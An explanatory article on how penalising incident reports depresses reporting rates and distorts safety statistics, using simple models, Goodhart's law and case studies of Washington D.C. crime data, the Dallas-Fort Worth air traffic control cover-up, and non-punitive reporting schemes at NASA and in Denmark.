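# How punishing incident reports distorts safety statistics

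## How a reported count can fall while incidents rise

Safety statistics are counts of things that went wrong or nearly did, such as aircraft flying too close together, infections caught in hospital, injuries to railway workers, and crashes of self-driving cars. Regulators use them to set fines and ratings, companies use them to set bonuses and award contracts, and the public uses them to judge whether a service is getting safer. Often the count depends on a person, rather than an instrument, to notice and record what happened. That person is frequently the one who made the mistake, or works for the organisation that will be held responsible for it. If a report brings punishment, people have a reason not to make one, and the statistics can then improve while the danger stays the same or grows.

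A few terms make the problem exact. An incident is an event that caused harm or could have caused it, whether or not anyone recorded it. The reported count is the number of incidents in the official record, and the reporting rate is the share of incidents that end up there. By definition, then:

reported count = incidents × reporting rate

People who read the statistics see only the reported count. They want to know the underlying risk, meaning the true frequency and severity of harm, but the count is a good guide to that only while the reporting rate stays constant.

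Suppose a company has 1,000 incidents in a year and its staff report 60% of them, or 600. The company then starts to dock pay for each reported incident. The next year there are 1,200 incidents, but staff report only 35% of them, or 420. The reported count has fallen by 30% even though incidents have risen by 20%, and the number of unreported incidents has nearly doubled, from 400 to 780. The count would have fallen at any reporting rate below 50%, so a drop of just over ten percentage points would have been enough to make safety appear to improve.

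### Why the danger can then grow

Missing reports do more than spoil the statistics. A report is also how an organisation learns that a handrail is loose or that two drugs have confusingly similar labels, and if nobody reports, nobody repairs. A simple model captures this:

next year's incidents = this year's incidents × (1 + g − c × reporting rate)

Here g is the rate at which incidents would grow if the organisation learned nothing from reports (equipment wears out, traffic increases, experienced staff leave), and c measures how strongly reports lead to repairs. If g = 0.10 and c = 0.25, incidents fall by 5% a year at 60% reporting and rise by 1.25% a year at 35%. Incidents start to rise when reporting drops below g/c, or 40%, because the organisation then makes repairs more slowly than new problems appear. These values are illustrative, not estimates for any industry.

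Two organisations that start with 1,000 incidents each, and differ only in their reporting rates, then develop like this:

| Year | Incidents at 60% reporting | Reported count | Incidents at 35% reporting | Reported count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 350 |
| 5 | 774 | 464 | 1,064 | 372 |
| 9 | 630 | 378 | 1,118 | 391 |

A regulator who ranked the two by reported count would rank the one that reports a smaller share of its incidents as safer every year until the ninth. By then it has 77% more incidents than the other.

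*Incident Learning Systems*, by Sveen, Sarriegi and Gonzalez, describes a much fuller version of this model, a computer simulation of an organisation over five years. It treats noticing an incident and reporting it as separate steps, so a reporting rate of 60% might mean that staff notice 75% of incidents and report 80% of those. In the simulation, each report also brings some recrimination on the reporter. Staff take about two years to forget recriminations but three months to forget a small reward for reporting.

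In one run the researchers cut the capacity for investigating reports to 95% of what the organisation needed. A backlog built up, investigators hurried, and staff became less likely to report because they saw fewer results. Harmful incidents rose substantially, but the reported number rose only a little. In another run the researchers cut recriminations by three quarters. Reports of harmful incidents climbed for twelve months and then settled slightly above their old level, although the true number of incidents had fallen. A manager who watched only the reports would have concluded that leniency made safety worse for a year and had no lasting benefit. Stronger rewards for reporting soon stopped having an effect when recriminations stayed in place, because each extra report brought more blame.

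Sveen and colleagues built the simulation from the general safety literature and did not fit it to one organisation's data. They assumed that blame discourages reporting, so the simulation cannot be evidence that it does. The simulation does show that the reported count can mislead in both directions, for years at a time. They cite one real observation that matches. After a Danish factory introduced an incident reporting system, reports rose for six months and then fell below their starting level. The researchers who studied the factory attributed the rise to a probable drop in under-reporting.

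### The choice to report

Why would a penalty lower the reporting rate? Take someone who knows that an incident has happened and has to decide whether to report it. Reporting costs C: a fine, a lost bonus, an unpleasant interview. If the person hides the incident, there is a probability d that someone finds out, and the cost is then C + K, where K is a concealment penalty, a punishment for the hiding itself. Hiding therefore costs d × (C + K) on average. It pays when that is less than C, or in other words when

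d < C / (C + K)

With C = 10 and K = 40, the threshold is 10/50, or 20%. If the chance of discovery is 15%, the average penalty is 7.5 for hiding an incident and 10 for reporting it, so a person who cares only about the penalty will not report it.

This is a special case of a result in Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1991). They showed that offenders will report themselves only if the sanction for reporting is no greater than the probability of being examined times the sanction for being caught.

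An authority can change any of the three terms in the inequality. It can lower C, which is the aim of protected reporting, a promise not to punish, within stated limits, an incident that someone reports. Halving C to 5 lowers the threshold to about 11%. The authority can also raise d, by inspecting more often or installing equipment that records incidents automatically, until the probability of discovery exceeds the threshold. Or it can raise K, which lowers the threshold to 10% when K = 90. American law on hazardous waste has a K of this kind. As Kaplow and Shavell note, a firm that fails to report a release of hazardous substances may face fines or imprisonment for the failure, apart from any penalty for the release.

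If K is zero, the threshold is 100%, so a rule that treats a hidden incident no worse than a reported one makes hiding the better choice unless discovery is certain. If an authority responds to a scandal by raising the penalty for all incidents without changing K, the threshold rises. In the example, raising C from 10 to 40 makes hiding the better choice whenever the chance of discovery is below 50%.

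C doesn't have to be an official punishment, either. Sveen and colleagues include pressure from workmates and the way an investigation is conducted, along with formal discipline, among the recriminations that discourage reporting. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026), a formal model of institutions that share warnings about possible money laundering, describes a case where C is simply more work. In its worked example, an institution that understates its suspicions loses only about 1.4% of the credit that a scoring rule would award it for honest reports, and it can expect fewer investigations and lower compliance costs.

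The threshold describes incentives and is a poor predictor of what any one person will do. Most people do not know d. Many report out of professional duty when it is plainly against their interest, and others are so afraid of being caught that they report when hiding the incident would serve them better. Because people differ in these ways, a higher C should lower the reporting rate gradually, as in the fall from 60% to 35% in the example above, rather than stop everyone from reporting at once.

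### Three routes to a better figure

There are at least three ways to lower a reported count without improving safety. Non-reporting means leaving an incident out of the record, as when a driver dents a parked car, sees nobody watching and drives off. Reclassification means recording an incident under a category that does not count against the reporter. For example, a school might log a fight as "horseplay", which is excluded from its total of violent incidents. Not looking means not using the tools or checks that would reveal an incident, as when a restaurant stops checking the temperature of its fridge and so has no record of the fridge getting too warm.

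The differences between these practices affect how to stop them. Reclassification leaves a record, so an auditor can compare an incident's description with its label. Kaplow and Shavell consider a version of their model in which people choose which of several acts to admit to. In the best scheme, the authority examines people who admit to a lesser act more often than those who admit to a grave one, and reserves the heaviest penalty for those who lied about which act they committed. Not looking for incidents is harder to deal with. The inequality above applies to someone who knows about an incident, so a concealment penalty does little to deter an organisation that arranged not to know, and the remedy would have to be a duty to check.

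A recent dispute over police statistics in Washington, D.C., involves two of the routes at once. The figures count crimes rather than accidents, but the structure is the same, since police commanders answered for numbers that their own officers produced. According to the House Oversight Committee's *MPD Interim Report* (2025), written by the committee's Republican majority, commanders testified that they were pressured and even instructed to record crimes as lesser offences that did not appear in the public daily crime report. The committee also found that the police chief often threatened and punished commanders who came to her with "spikes in crime", as Newsday (2025) reported, which is a high C in the terms used above. A 554-page internal police report later found that senior officers had reclassified hundreds of crimes as lesser offences, according to The Washington Times (2026). Thirteen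 officers went on administrative leave, but neither of two investigations found grounds for criminal charges, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported in *Washington crime stats system experienced a systemic breakdown of internal controls* (2026).

In *The Metropolitan Police Department’s Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls*, the D.C. Office of the Inspector General (2026) examined the department's checks on crime data rather than anyone's motives. It found that the department once had a unit outside the patrol chain of command that compared each classification with the officer's written account and could send reports back. The department disbanded the unit around 2013 and never replaced it. The division responsible for spotting internal risks had never assessed the accuracy of crime reporting. This comes close to not looking for errors, but the inspectors describe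 a decade of neglect, and their findings don't show that anyone closed the unit to make the figures look better.

In August 2025 a police supervisor told a dispatcher to log three calls under a single number, believing they concerned one event. The dispatcher asked for clarification, and the calls turned out to be about three separate burglaries. Staff told the inspectors that such cases were uncommon, and the supervisor seems to have made an honest mistake. If no one had caught it, the count would still have been two burglaries too low, just as if the supervisor had done it deliberately.

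### Goodhart's law and its relatives

Social scientists have known the general problem for about half a century. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked, in a discussion of monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He was speaking at a conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, and he called the comment a throwaway remark. *What is Goodhart’s Law?* (Steele, 1999) adds that the regularity may have been genuine, but held because of the institutions in place when the data were collected. A count of incidents can likewise track risk quite well for years while reporting is harmless, then stop doing so as soon as someone ties a bonus to it.

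According to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018), the American social scientist Donald Campbell probably had the idea first. Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to falsify it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was supposed to track. The second half goes further than Goodhart's law because it covers the damage in the repair model above, where the penalty makes the count less accurate and the missed repairs then make the work less safe. Campbell gave police figures as one example. He wrote that during President Nixon's crackdown on crime, departments improved their numbers by not recording crimes and by downgrading them to less serious ones.

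The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article about the auditing of British universities.

All three statements are imprecise about why the measure fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which raises the question of which one applies when people stop reporting.

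In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting the best scores also selects for luck, even if nobody cheats. In a ranking of fifty hospitals by reported infections, the top places will go partly to safe hospitals and partly to hospitals whose staff, for whatever reason, report little. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It does some harm in safety statistics, but it cannot explain why a count drops after a penalty is introduced.

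In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, the ordinary relationship between measure and goal breaks down at unusual values. An example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can withstand. A safety record of zero may be similar. The difference between twelve reported incidents and ten probably reflects some difference in risk, but a large, busy site with no reported incidents has quite possibly stopped reporting them.

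In the causal variant, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the reported count and the actual number of incidents. For example, a ministry does this when it narrows its definition of a reportable injury.

Not reporting incidents for fear of a penalty belongs mainly to the adversarial variant, in which someone whose goals differ from the regulator's causes the failure. Manheim and Garrabrant divide this variant into two kinds. In the first, which includes Campbell's law, the agent already has its own goals and exploits a measure it knows the regulator will use. In the second, the regulator creates the motive by attaching an incentive to the measure. The two authors call this the cobra effect, after a possibly apocryphal story in which British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In the formal version, the agent finds a variable that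 affects the measure and that the regulator had not observed or had assumed to be constant, and changes it.

The regulator reads a change in the count as a change in incidents, which is correct if the reporting rate is constant. But penalizing reported incidents gives everyone a reason to lower that rate. Reporting fewer incidents costs nothing and lowers the count immediately, while reducing the incidents themselves takes money and time and may not work.

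### The other explanation: deterrence

A falling count may still be good news, since penalties are meant to make people more careful and presumably sometimes do. If staff at the company whose count fell from 600 to 420 kept reporting 60% of incidents, the penalty reduced incidents by 30%, from 1,000 to 700. If reporting fell to 35%, incidents rose to 1,200. If reporting fell to 50%, there were 840 incidents, so the penalty made the work 16% safer but also discouraged reporting. The count is 420 in all three cases, so the count alone doesn't show whether the penalty prevented incidents or stopped people from reporting them.

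The theory that explains why people don't report incidents also predicts that heavier sanctions will, within limits, reduce harmful acts. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, people commit a harmful act only if their gain from it exceeds the sanction for reporting it or the expected sanction for hiding it, whichever is smaller.

Their main result is that an authority can deter incidents and still get them reported. With C = 10 and K = 40 again, and a 10% chance of discovery, nobody reports because the expected penalty for hiding an incident is only 5. Suppose the authority cuts the penalty for a reported incident to just under 5 and leaves the total for a discovered concealment at 50. Reporting now carries the smaller expected penalty, so the incidents enter the record. People still have almost exactly as much reason to avoid incidents, since the expected penalty for one is still about 5. The authority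 also saves money because it no longer has to examine the people who came forward.

It is unclear how far this applies to safety. The model covers acts that people choose for gain, and it assumes that an examination always finds the truth. A haulage firm that skips brake inspections to save money fits it well. A nurse who misreads a label at the end of a night shift didn't choose to and gained nothing by it, so a penalty can prevent that incident only if it makes the nurse more careful beforehand. Deterrence is therefore more plausible for incidents that come from decisions than for those that come from slips, though people may stay silent about either kind.

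The dispute in Washington is about the same question. Five days after the Republican report, the committee's Democratic staff replied with *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration’s Attacks* (2025), which argued that crime in the city really had fallen significantly since 2023. The two reports can both be right on this point, since officers can downgrade hundreds of offences while crime is falling. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General did not settle the dispute, because its inspection did not aim to test whether the published figures were reliable.

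It would help to have an independent count of the same incidents from a source that the reporter does not control. Counts that follow different rules can differ even when both are correct. For 2025 the Washington police listed 126 homicides and the FBI's national system listed 116, and the inspectors judged both numbers correct for this reason. Emergency calls are a more promising check, since a separate city office takes them before the police write anything down. The inspectors recommended that a new review unit compare calls with incident reports. The police accepted all five of their recommendations but declined to let the unit analyse how the city office had first classified the calls.

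## Controller errors at Dallas-Fort Worth, 1996 to 2008

The radar facility that guides aircraft into and out of Dallas-Fort Worth International Airport recorded its radar data and could have used the recordings to count errors independently. For about seven years, though, supervisors who suspected that aircraft had come too close together began by asking the controllers rather than replaying the recordings. After investigators ended this practice in 2004, reported errors rose from 2 in about six months to 36 in the next six. Managers later kept errors out of the count by other means, often by blaming pilots for them.

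### Errors and their consequences

*Audit of Controls Over the Reporting of Operational Errors* (Stefani, 2004) describes how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) divides up American air traffic control. Controllers in a tower handle aircraft on the ground and within 5 miles of the airport. A terminal radar approach control facility, or TRACON, handles them from about 5 to 50 miles out. Its controllers use radar to tell pilots when to turn, climb and descend, so that arrivals from several directions line up for the runways. Twenty en route centres handle flights farther out and higher up.

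An operational error occurs when a controller lets aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. At a TRACON, the usual minimum was 3 miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Two aircraft 2 miles apart at the same altitude counted as an error, but not if one was 1,500 feet above the other. An operational deviation occurs when an aircraft enters another controller's airspace without coordination. If a pilot causes the problem, for example by climbing past the assigned altitude, it is a pilot deviation and does not count against the controller.

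Under the FAA's (2002) quality assurance rules, a supervisor had to take a controller off duty as soon as staffing allowed if the controller seemed to have made an error. After a minor error, the controller went back to work once the preliminary investigation was over. After a more serious one, a supervisor could keep the controller off the radar for a review of the recordings, a skills test and possibly retraining. Controllers with a poor record could also lose their certification for a position and have to earn it again. The error stayed in the controller's training file for two and a half years, or for one year if it was minor.

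These consequences were fairly mild under the written rules. They barred decertification for minor errors and called reporting "without fear of reprisal" an absolute requirement. Even so, when the FAA took controllers' names off error reports in 2009, it presented the change as a move away from a punitive system, according to AINonline's *FAA Changes Controller Error Reporting* (2009).

### Asking instead of replaying

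TRACONs had no automatic alarm for lost separation, so they depended on staff to notice errors. Staff could check a suspected error by replaying recorded radar and radio traffic, but Dallas avoided doing so, according to *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (Mead, 2005). Kenneth Mead, inspector general of the FAA's parent department, the Department of Transportation, found that from about 1996 supervisors instead asked the controllers involved whether they had kept aircraft far enough apart. If they said yes, the inquiry ended. Staff replayed the recordings only if a controller admitted that separation was lost, or might have been. In October 2000 the facility's manager wrote that "IN NO CASE" could staff use the data "until an error is declared".

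This is an unusually clear case of not looking, because the facility owned the tool and had an order against using it. In the inequality d < C / (C + K), the probability of discovery, d, was close to zero for a controller who denied an error, so even a small penalty was enough to make denial the better choice.

Outside warnings did not help much either. On 17 May 2004 an aircraft's collision-avoidance system warned its crew to take evasive action. The supervisor on duty asked for the recordings, but an operations manager told him to interview the controllers first and reminded him of the rule. Both controllers said they had kept the aircraft apart, and the supervisor closed the inquiry. When Mead's investigators replayed the data, they found the two aircraft had come within 1.36 miles and 800 feet of each other. They also found two more errors involving these aircraft and a third.

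Anne Whiteman, a controller at the airport, exposed the practice. She first complained to her superiors in 1998. In 2002 she reported three incidents to government hotlines, and FAA headquarters confirmed that two were unreported errors, but its investigator treated them as isolated cases and did not discover the rule. In March 2004 she went to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that protects whistleblowers, and it referred her allegations to the department. Whiteman later sought damages for retaliation. According to Claims Journal (2008), she said that she had lost her job in the radar room and that someone had tried to run her car off the road. The FAA said it does not retaliate against people who raise safety concerns.

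Between 1 January and 24 June 2004 the TRACON reported 2 errors. On 25 June a new manager, who had not known about the restriction, ordered her staff to replay the recordings for every suspected error, and by the end of December they had confirmed 36. If errors were equally common in both halves of the year, the earlier reporting rate was at most 2 in 36, or about 6%. Actual errors could not plausibly have risen eighteenfold within days of a change in the rules.

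Mead's team also gathered more direct evidence by replaying 15 suspected errors from May and June that supervisors had dismissed. It found that 5 were real. The new rule did not expose every error at first. On 26 June, staff failed to report another one while investigators were in the building.

Stefani counted 16 of the 36 errors in just over five weeks, up to 1 August, which leaves about 20 for the next five months. The rate fell from roughly 13 a month to 4. Controllers may have become more careful once they knew that supervisors would check, or supervisors may have become less willing to suspect an error. It is impossible to tell which from the count.

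None of the 36 errors was of high severity, but 28 were moderate. A further analysis of the examples in Mead's report concluded that they were losses of separation but not near mid-air collisions, according to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Analysis of Disclosures, Agency Investigation and Report, Whistleblower Comments*. The old figures therefore hid many errors, but probably not a series of near-crashes.

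Whiteman largely blamed a scheme, begun in January 2002, that gave all controllers four hours off if the facility went 90 days without an error. Mead concluded that the scheme was not a significant factor, and the dates support him. Supervisors had stopped replaying recordings about five years before it began, and they still weren't replaying them more than a year after it ended. Controllers earned the time off only once, and the FAA dropped the scheme because 90 days without an error seemed unrealistic. The reward still gave controllers a reason to keep quiet, and it may have tempted some to deny an error while it lasted.

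The former manager's incentives are a more likely explanation. One supervisor told investigators that the manager had said his own performance ratings depended on the number of errors and employee grievances at the facility. The same supervisor once broke the rule by replaying a near-collision, and found several errors. He said the manager screamed at him in a hallway, told him that replays would "infuriate the union", and destroyed his notes and tapes. This is one man's account, but the manager admitted destroying a report on a confirmed error. The manager also claimed that the rule came from an agreement with the controllers' union, but investigators could not find the agreement.

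### The national figures for 2003

The FAA reviewed its other TRACONs and concluded that only Dallas investigated errors in this way. But all of them relied on staff to report errors, and national rules prevented them from replaying recordings at random to look for errors that nobody had reported. The en route centres worked differently. Their software sounded an alarm and made a log entry whenever aircraft lost separation, and quality staff audited the log every week. Stefani's audit compares the two groups:

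| | En route centres | TRACONs and towers |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | 20 | 504 |
| Automatic detection | Yes | No |
| Share of traffic | About 1/4 | About 3/4 |
| Errors recorded, fiscal year 2003 | 684 | 501 |
| Errors first reported by outsiders | 24 (4%) | 108 (22%) |
| Hotline complaints, April 2002 to May 2004 | 22 | 120 |

The centres recorded 684 errors with a quarter of the traffic, while TRACONs and towers recorded 501 with three quarters, so the centres recorded about four times as many per unit of traffic. This doesn't show that TRACONs and towers reported only a quarter of their errors, because the rules and the work differ. Centres must generally keep aircraft 5 miles apart, so a gap of 4 miles at the same altitude is an error there but often legal near an airport. Controllers near an airport can also sometimes let pilots who see each other keep their own distance. A flight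 tends to spend longer in a centre's airspace than in a tower's, which gives more time for errors. Most errors that towers reported, 104 of 142, happened on the ground, where the work has little in common with separating aircraft at cruising altitude.

Automatic detection can also catch losses of separation too small for a controller to see on the screen, so part of the gap may be errors that nobody at a TRACON noticed rather than errors that someone hid. But TRACONs and towers handle more aircraft in less space, which should produce more errors.

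The share of errors first reported by outsiders is better evidence of under-reporting, because it does not depend on how many errors each kind of work produces. Pilots, neighbouring facilities and other outsiders were the first to report 22% of the errors at TRACONs and towers. In one severe case, a TRACON learned of its error when the pilot called 14 days later. The hotline complaints also suggest under-reporting but are weaker evidence. The FAA confirmed only 12 of the 160 complaints it and the inspector general received, partly because it often lacked recordings or other details. The Dallas figures are more convincing than any of these comparisons, because the airport, airspace and separation rules did not change when supervisors began to replay the recordings.

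### Blaming the pilots

By October 2005 the problem at Dallas seemed to be over. Whiteman received a public service award, and the head of the agency that had taken up her case said her disclosure "had a happy ending", according to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *FAA Whistleblower Anne Whiteman Receives 2005 Special Counsel's Public Servant Award* (2005).

In 2007 Whiteman and two other whistleblowers came forward with new allegations. Scovel (2008), a later inspector general, found in *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* that managers now replayed the recordings but routinely misclassified what they saw. Between November 2005 and July 2007 they misclassified 52 operational errors and 10 operational deviations. They recorded 39 of these 62 events as pilot deviations and 23 as "non-events", meaning that the aircraft had supposedly stayed far enough apart. Investigators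 did not examine the months before November 2005, so the practice may have begun earlier.

Of the 52 errors, 3 were in category A and 12 in category B, the two most serious categories. In one category A case, in February 2006, a controller cleared a Continental Airlines flight for a visual approach although its pilot had not reported seeing the American Eagle flight ahead. The aircraft came within 0.64 miles of each other at the same altitude, and managers filed the event as a pilot deviation. Scovel noted that the airport had gone more than ten years without a serious accident and that no accident had ever been attributed to a Dallas controller. Accidents are so rare, however, that their absence is weak evidence of whether the risk was rising or falling.

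Managers used several methods to avoid classifying events as controller errors. Readings from the airport's three radar sensors could differ by up to 300 feet for the same event, and managers sometimes chose a sensor that showed enough separation over the one that fed the controller's screen. They closed other inquiries on the grounds that the controller and pilot had coordinated properly, although recordings showed that the coordination came after the loss of separation. Investigators also found 11 errors, not included in the 62, that arose because the assistant manager had authorised a landing procedure that broke the separation rules. He maintained that the procedure was allowed and that these were not errors.

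An event filed as a pilot deviation could then disappear. FAA inspectors were supposed to verify independently that the pilot was at fault, but they sometimes accepted the TRACON's finding. If the pilot's airline had a voluntary safety reporting programme, the inspectors sent the case there without reviewing it. When the programme's officials decided that the pilot had not caused the event, they dropped the case and did not send it back to Dallas. At least three pilots received letters of warning or correction for events that were controller errors.

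The facility had a quality assurance manager to check classifications, but this person reported to the TRACON's manager and assistant manager, who wrote the quality manager's performance evaluation and had an interest in a low error count. The operations manager and the quality manager could close a "non-event" case without anyone else reviewing it.

Scovel found "compelling evidence" that the misclassification was intentional. The assistant manager and an operations manager told investigators that they saw it as their job to avoid blaming controllers, within the rules. FAA staff outside the facility had warned managers that some of the pilot deviations were obvious operational errors, but the managers ignored the warnings. From March to July 2007, 8 of 32 pilot deviations at Dallas (25%) should have been classified as operational errors, compared with 14 of 533 (about 3%) at other TRACONs.

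That comparison may exaggerate the difference, because investigators examined recordings for all the Dallas cases but only a sample elsewhere. However, a later audit suggests that this does not explain the whole difference. Dobbs (2009), in *FAA's Process for Reporting and Investigating Operational Errors*, checked 166 pilot deviations at 13 other facilities and found one that should have been classified as an operational error. He also checked 206 other events and found two that were misclassified.

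Scovel could not establish why the managers did it. He found no instruction from FAA leaders and no evidence that performance pay influenced them. Pay rises under the FAA's main scheme depended on the whole agency meeting at least 27 of 30 targets, only one of which concerned operational errors, so a single TRACON could hardly affect the outcome. Low counts did bring recognition. In August 2007, during the investigation, the FAA named Dallas its region's large TRACON of the year, and the number of errors was one of the criteria. Managers may also have wanted to protect their controllers, or to avoid taking them off radar duty at a busy facility. The second phase is therefore strong evidence that managers falsified the count, but much weaker evidence that they did so from fear of punishment.

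### Why the first remedies failed

By the time Mead reported in February 2005, the FAA had already made replays compulsory at Dallas and replaced the quality assurance manager. It had put managers and supervisors on performance improvement plans for breaking the investigation rules, and individual controllers on similar plans for failing to report errors, in effect a penalty for concealment. It had also promised two years of unannounced inspections. Mead recommended that national rules require a replay for every suspected error, and his office had asked for random audits of recordings.

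These measures mostly addressed the failure to examine the data, which supervisors now had to review. But the same facility still interpreted the data, and the new quality manager answered to the facility's managers. Whiteman had warned that keeping the same top management would prevent real change. The manager who had ordered the replays in 2004 and promised accurate reporting was among the seven whom Scovel held responsible.

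The unannounced inspections that might have caught the reclassification ended in June 2005. After that, FAA safety staff reviewed some radar data from offices in Washington and Boston and had the TRACON fill in a self-assessment, in which it declared itself in "100% compliance". They did not verify this, but told the inspector general's office that Dallas was reporting errors properly. Dobbs found that the headquarters office responsible for such checks had shrunk from 79 employees to 24 over ten years. FAA evaluators audited the facility in March 2007 and called its process for reviewing incidents "commendable", although managers had used that process to dismiss 23 of the 62 misclassified events.

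In 2008 Scovel recommended that the FAA replace the facility's management and take quality assurance away from local managers at every air traffic facility. He wanted an FAA office outside the air traffic organisation to take over unannounced audits at Dallas. He also asked the FAA to re-examine the 38 pilot deviation reports and to install automatic detection software sooner. Dallas was not due to get it until 2011, although the facility had been a test site and already had the equipment.

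The FAA removed the manager and assistant manager and promised an independent quality team to classify incidents nationwide, according to ATC Network's *FAA Takes Steps to Ensure Proper Reporting of Operational Errors*. The agency had also just agreed with the controllers' union on a programme for reporting safety concerns without punishment.

TRACONs and towers already had to audit two hours of their own radar data each month, but in six months these audits had found no operational errors. Headquarters then began to check the audits without warning, and within three months facilities found 10 errors and 3 minor losses of separation. In March 2009 the FAA planned to have software to detect errors automatically at every TRACON by the end of the year, but at first only for the monthly audits. It had set no date for continuous use, which managers worried would produce too many alerts about tiny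 errors.

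## Aviation programmes that protect people who report

Compulsory replays at Dallas worked by making hidden errors more likely to be discovered. Regulators can also make it safer to admit errors. NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and controllers since 1976, Denmark passed a law in 2001 to protect people who report incidents, and the FAA began a programme for its own controllers in 2008. These programmes have brought in many reports of incidents that would probably have gone unrecorded. The FAA also attributed most of a 53% one-year rise in officially recorded controller errors to better reporting, but the figures suggest that protection explains little of that rise.

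### What a just culture protects

None of these programmes protects all behaviour. GAIN, a network of airlines, unions, manufacturers and regulators, set out the usual principle in a guide to just culture from around 2004. Staff should feel safe to report their mistakes, but they should also know which behaviour will still be punished. GAIN argued that staff themselves would not find a blanket amnesty credible.

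The guide draws the line between negligence and recklessness. A negligent person fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed, while a reckless person sees the risk and takes it anyway. To judge a case, investigators can ask a colleague with similar training and experience whether they would have acted differently in the same circumstances. If the answer is "probably not", blame serves no purpose.

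Lawyers disagree about whether to punish negligence. The guide quotes the American Law Institute's argument that the prospect of punishment gives people a motive to take care before they act. The opposing argument is that a threat cannot deter people who don't know they are taking a risk, such as the nurse who misreads a label. A just culture accepts some loss of deterrence in return for more reports.

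The law can undermine a regulator's promise of leniency. New Zealand's aviation authority tried to act only against recklessness, but the Civil Aviation Act also made carelessness an offence. The authority believed this made many people hesitate to report safety failures. Alaska Airlines, by contrast, penalised concealment in its own scheme. Employees could lose their protection if they withheld details or took too long to report an incident, normally more than 24 hours.

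### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots about the incident, but no system existed to tell pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

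The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975 and asked NASA, which can't fine a pilot or suspend a licence, to collect the reports. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* recounts that the FAA chose NASA because it recognised that people would not trust a programme run by the agency that enforced the rules.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how the system works. A pilot who climbs 500 feet above the assigned altitude, for example, fills in a form on paper or online and sends it to NASA. Staff there first check whether it describes a crime or an accident. They pass reports of crimes, with names included, to the Department of Justice and the FAA. They pass reports of accidents, also with names, to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates them.

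An analyst then reads the report. NASA employs active and retired pilots for this work, as well as retired controllers and mechanics. The pilot's name and contact details are on a separate strip of the form, so the analyst can contact the pilot with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the pilot as a receipt and keeps no copy. The analyst also deletes any other details that could identify the pilot or anyone else in the report. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA after removing the names.

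The pilot gets two kinds of protection. The FAA will not ask NASA for the report or use it as evidence, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA may still learn of the altitude error in another way, perhaps from a controller, and find that the pilot broke the rules. Even then it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
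- the FAA had not found the pilot guilty of another violation in the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she should have known about it.

The stamped strip serves as proof of the report. A pilot who keeps quiet risks the full penalty if the error comes to light, while an eligible pilot who reports it risks neither a fine nor a suspension. Reporting is therefore the better choice, however small the chance of discovery. Without the 10-day limit, a pilot could wait to see whether the FAA noticed the error before reporting it.

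NASA received about 400 reports a month in the programme's early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Reporting is voluntary, more people fly and work in aviation than in 1976, and online forms are easier to send, so the increase does not mean that American flying became 22 times as dangerous. Staff do not verify the reports, according to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*. The reports can reveal that a hazard exists but not how common it is.

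### Denmark's 2001 law

Reporters in Denmark lost some of their protection in 1997, when the aviation regulator had to reveal the contents of incident reports under the country's freedom of information law. The number of reports in 1998 was half that of 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the regulator's directors. The number of incidents seldom halves in two years, so the most likely explanation is that people reported fewer of them. If so, the prospect of publicity can discourage reports even when the official penalties stay the same.

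In 2000 the head of the Danish air traffic controllers' association went on prime-time television to describe the obstacles to reporting incidents, and a parliamentary committee took up the issue. Parliament then voted unanimously to change the law. Denmark described the new law in *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System* (2003), a paper for a conference of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. From August 2001 it was illegal not to report an incident and illegal for the authorities to disclose a report, and people could not be prosecuted on the basis of what they had reported.

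According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), a controller who lets two aircraft come too close together has 72 hours to file a report. The supervisor on duty puts the report in a locked compartment that only safety investigators can open. The investigators collect radar and voice recordings, interview the controller and recommend changes within ten weeks. They may give the controller's name to management only in cases of gross negligence, substance abuse or doubtful competence.

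Immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The employer can also retrain controllers or take them off certain duties if the purpose is to restore their competence rather than punish them. Controllers may still see these measures as punishment.

The law makes it less risky to report an incident and allows fines for failing to report one. It also makes concealment more likely to be discovered, because pilots and controllers both have to report. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller keeps immunity only by reporting it too. A controller who stays silent is therefore relying on the pilot not to have noticed the mistake, or to break the law by not reporting it.

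According to Denmark's paper, reports about flight operations rose by more than 75% over the first two years. The regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, and about 870 of them (roughly 24%) concerned air traffic control.

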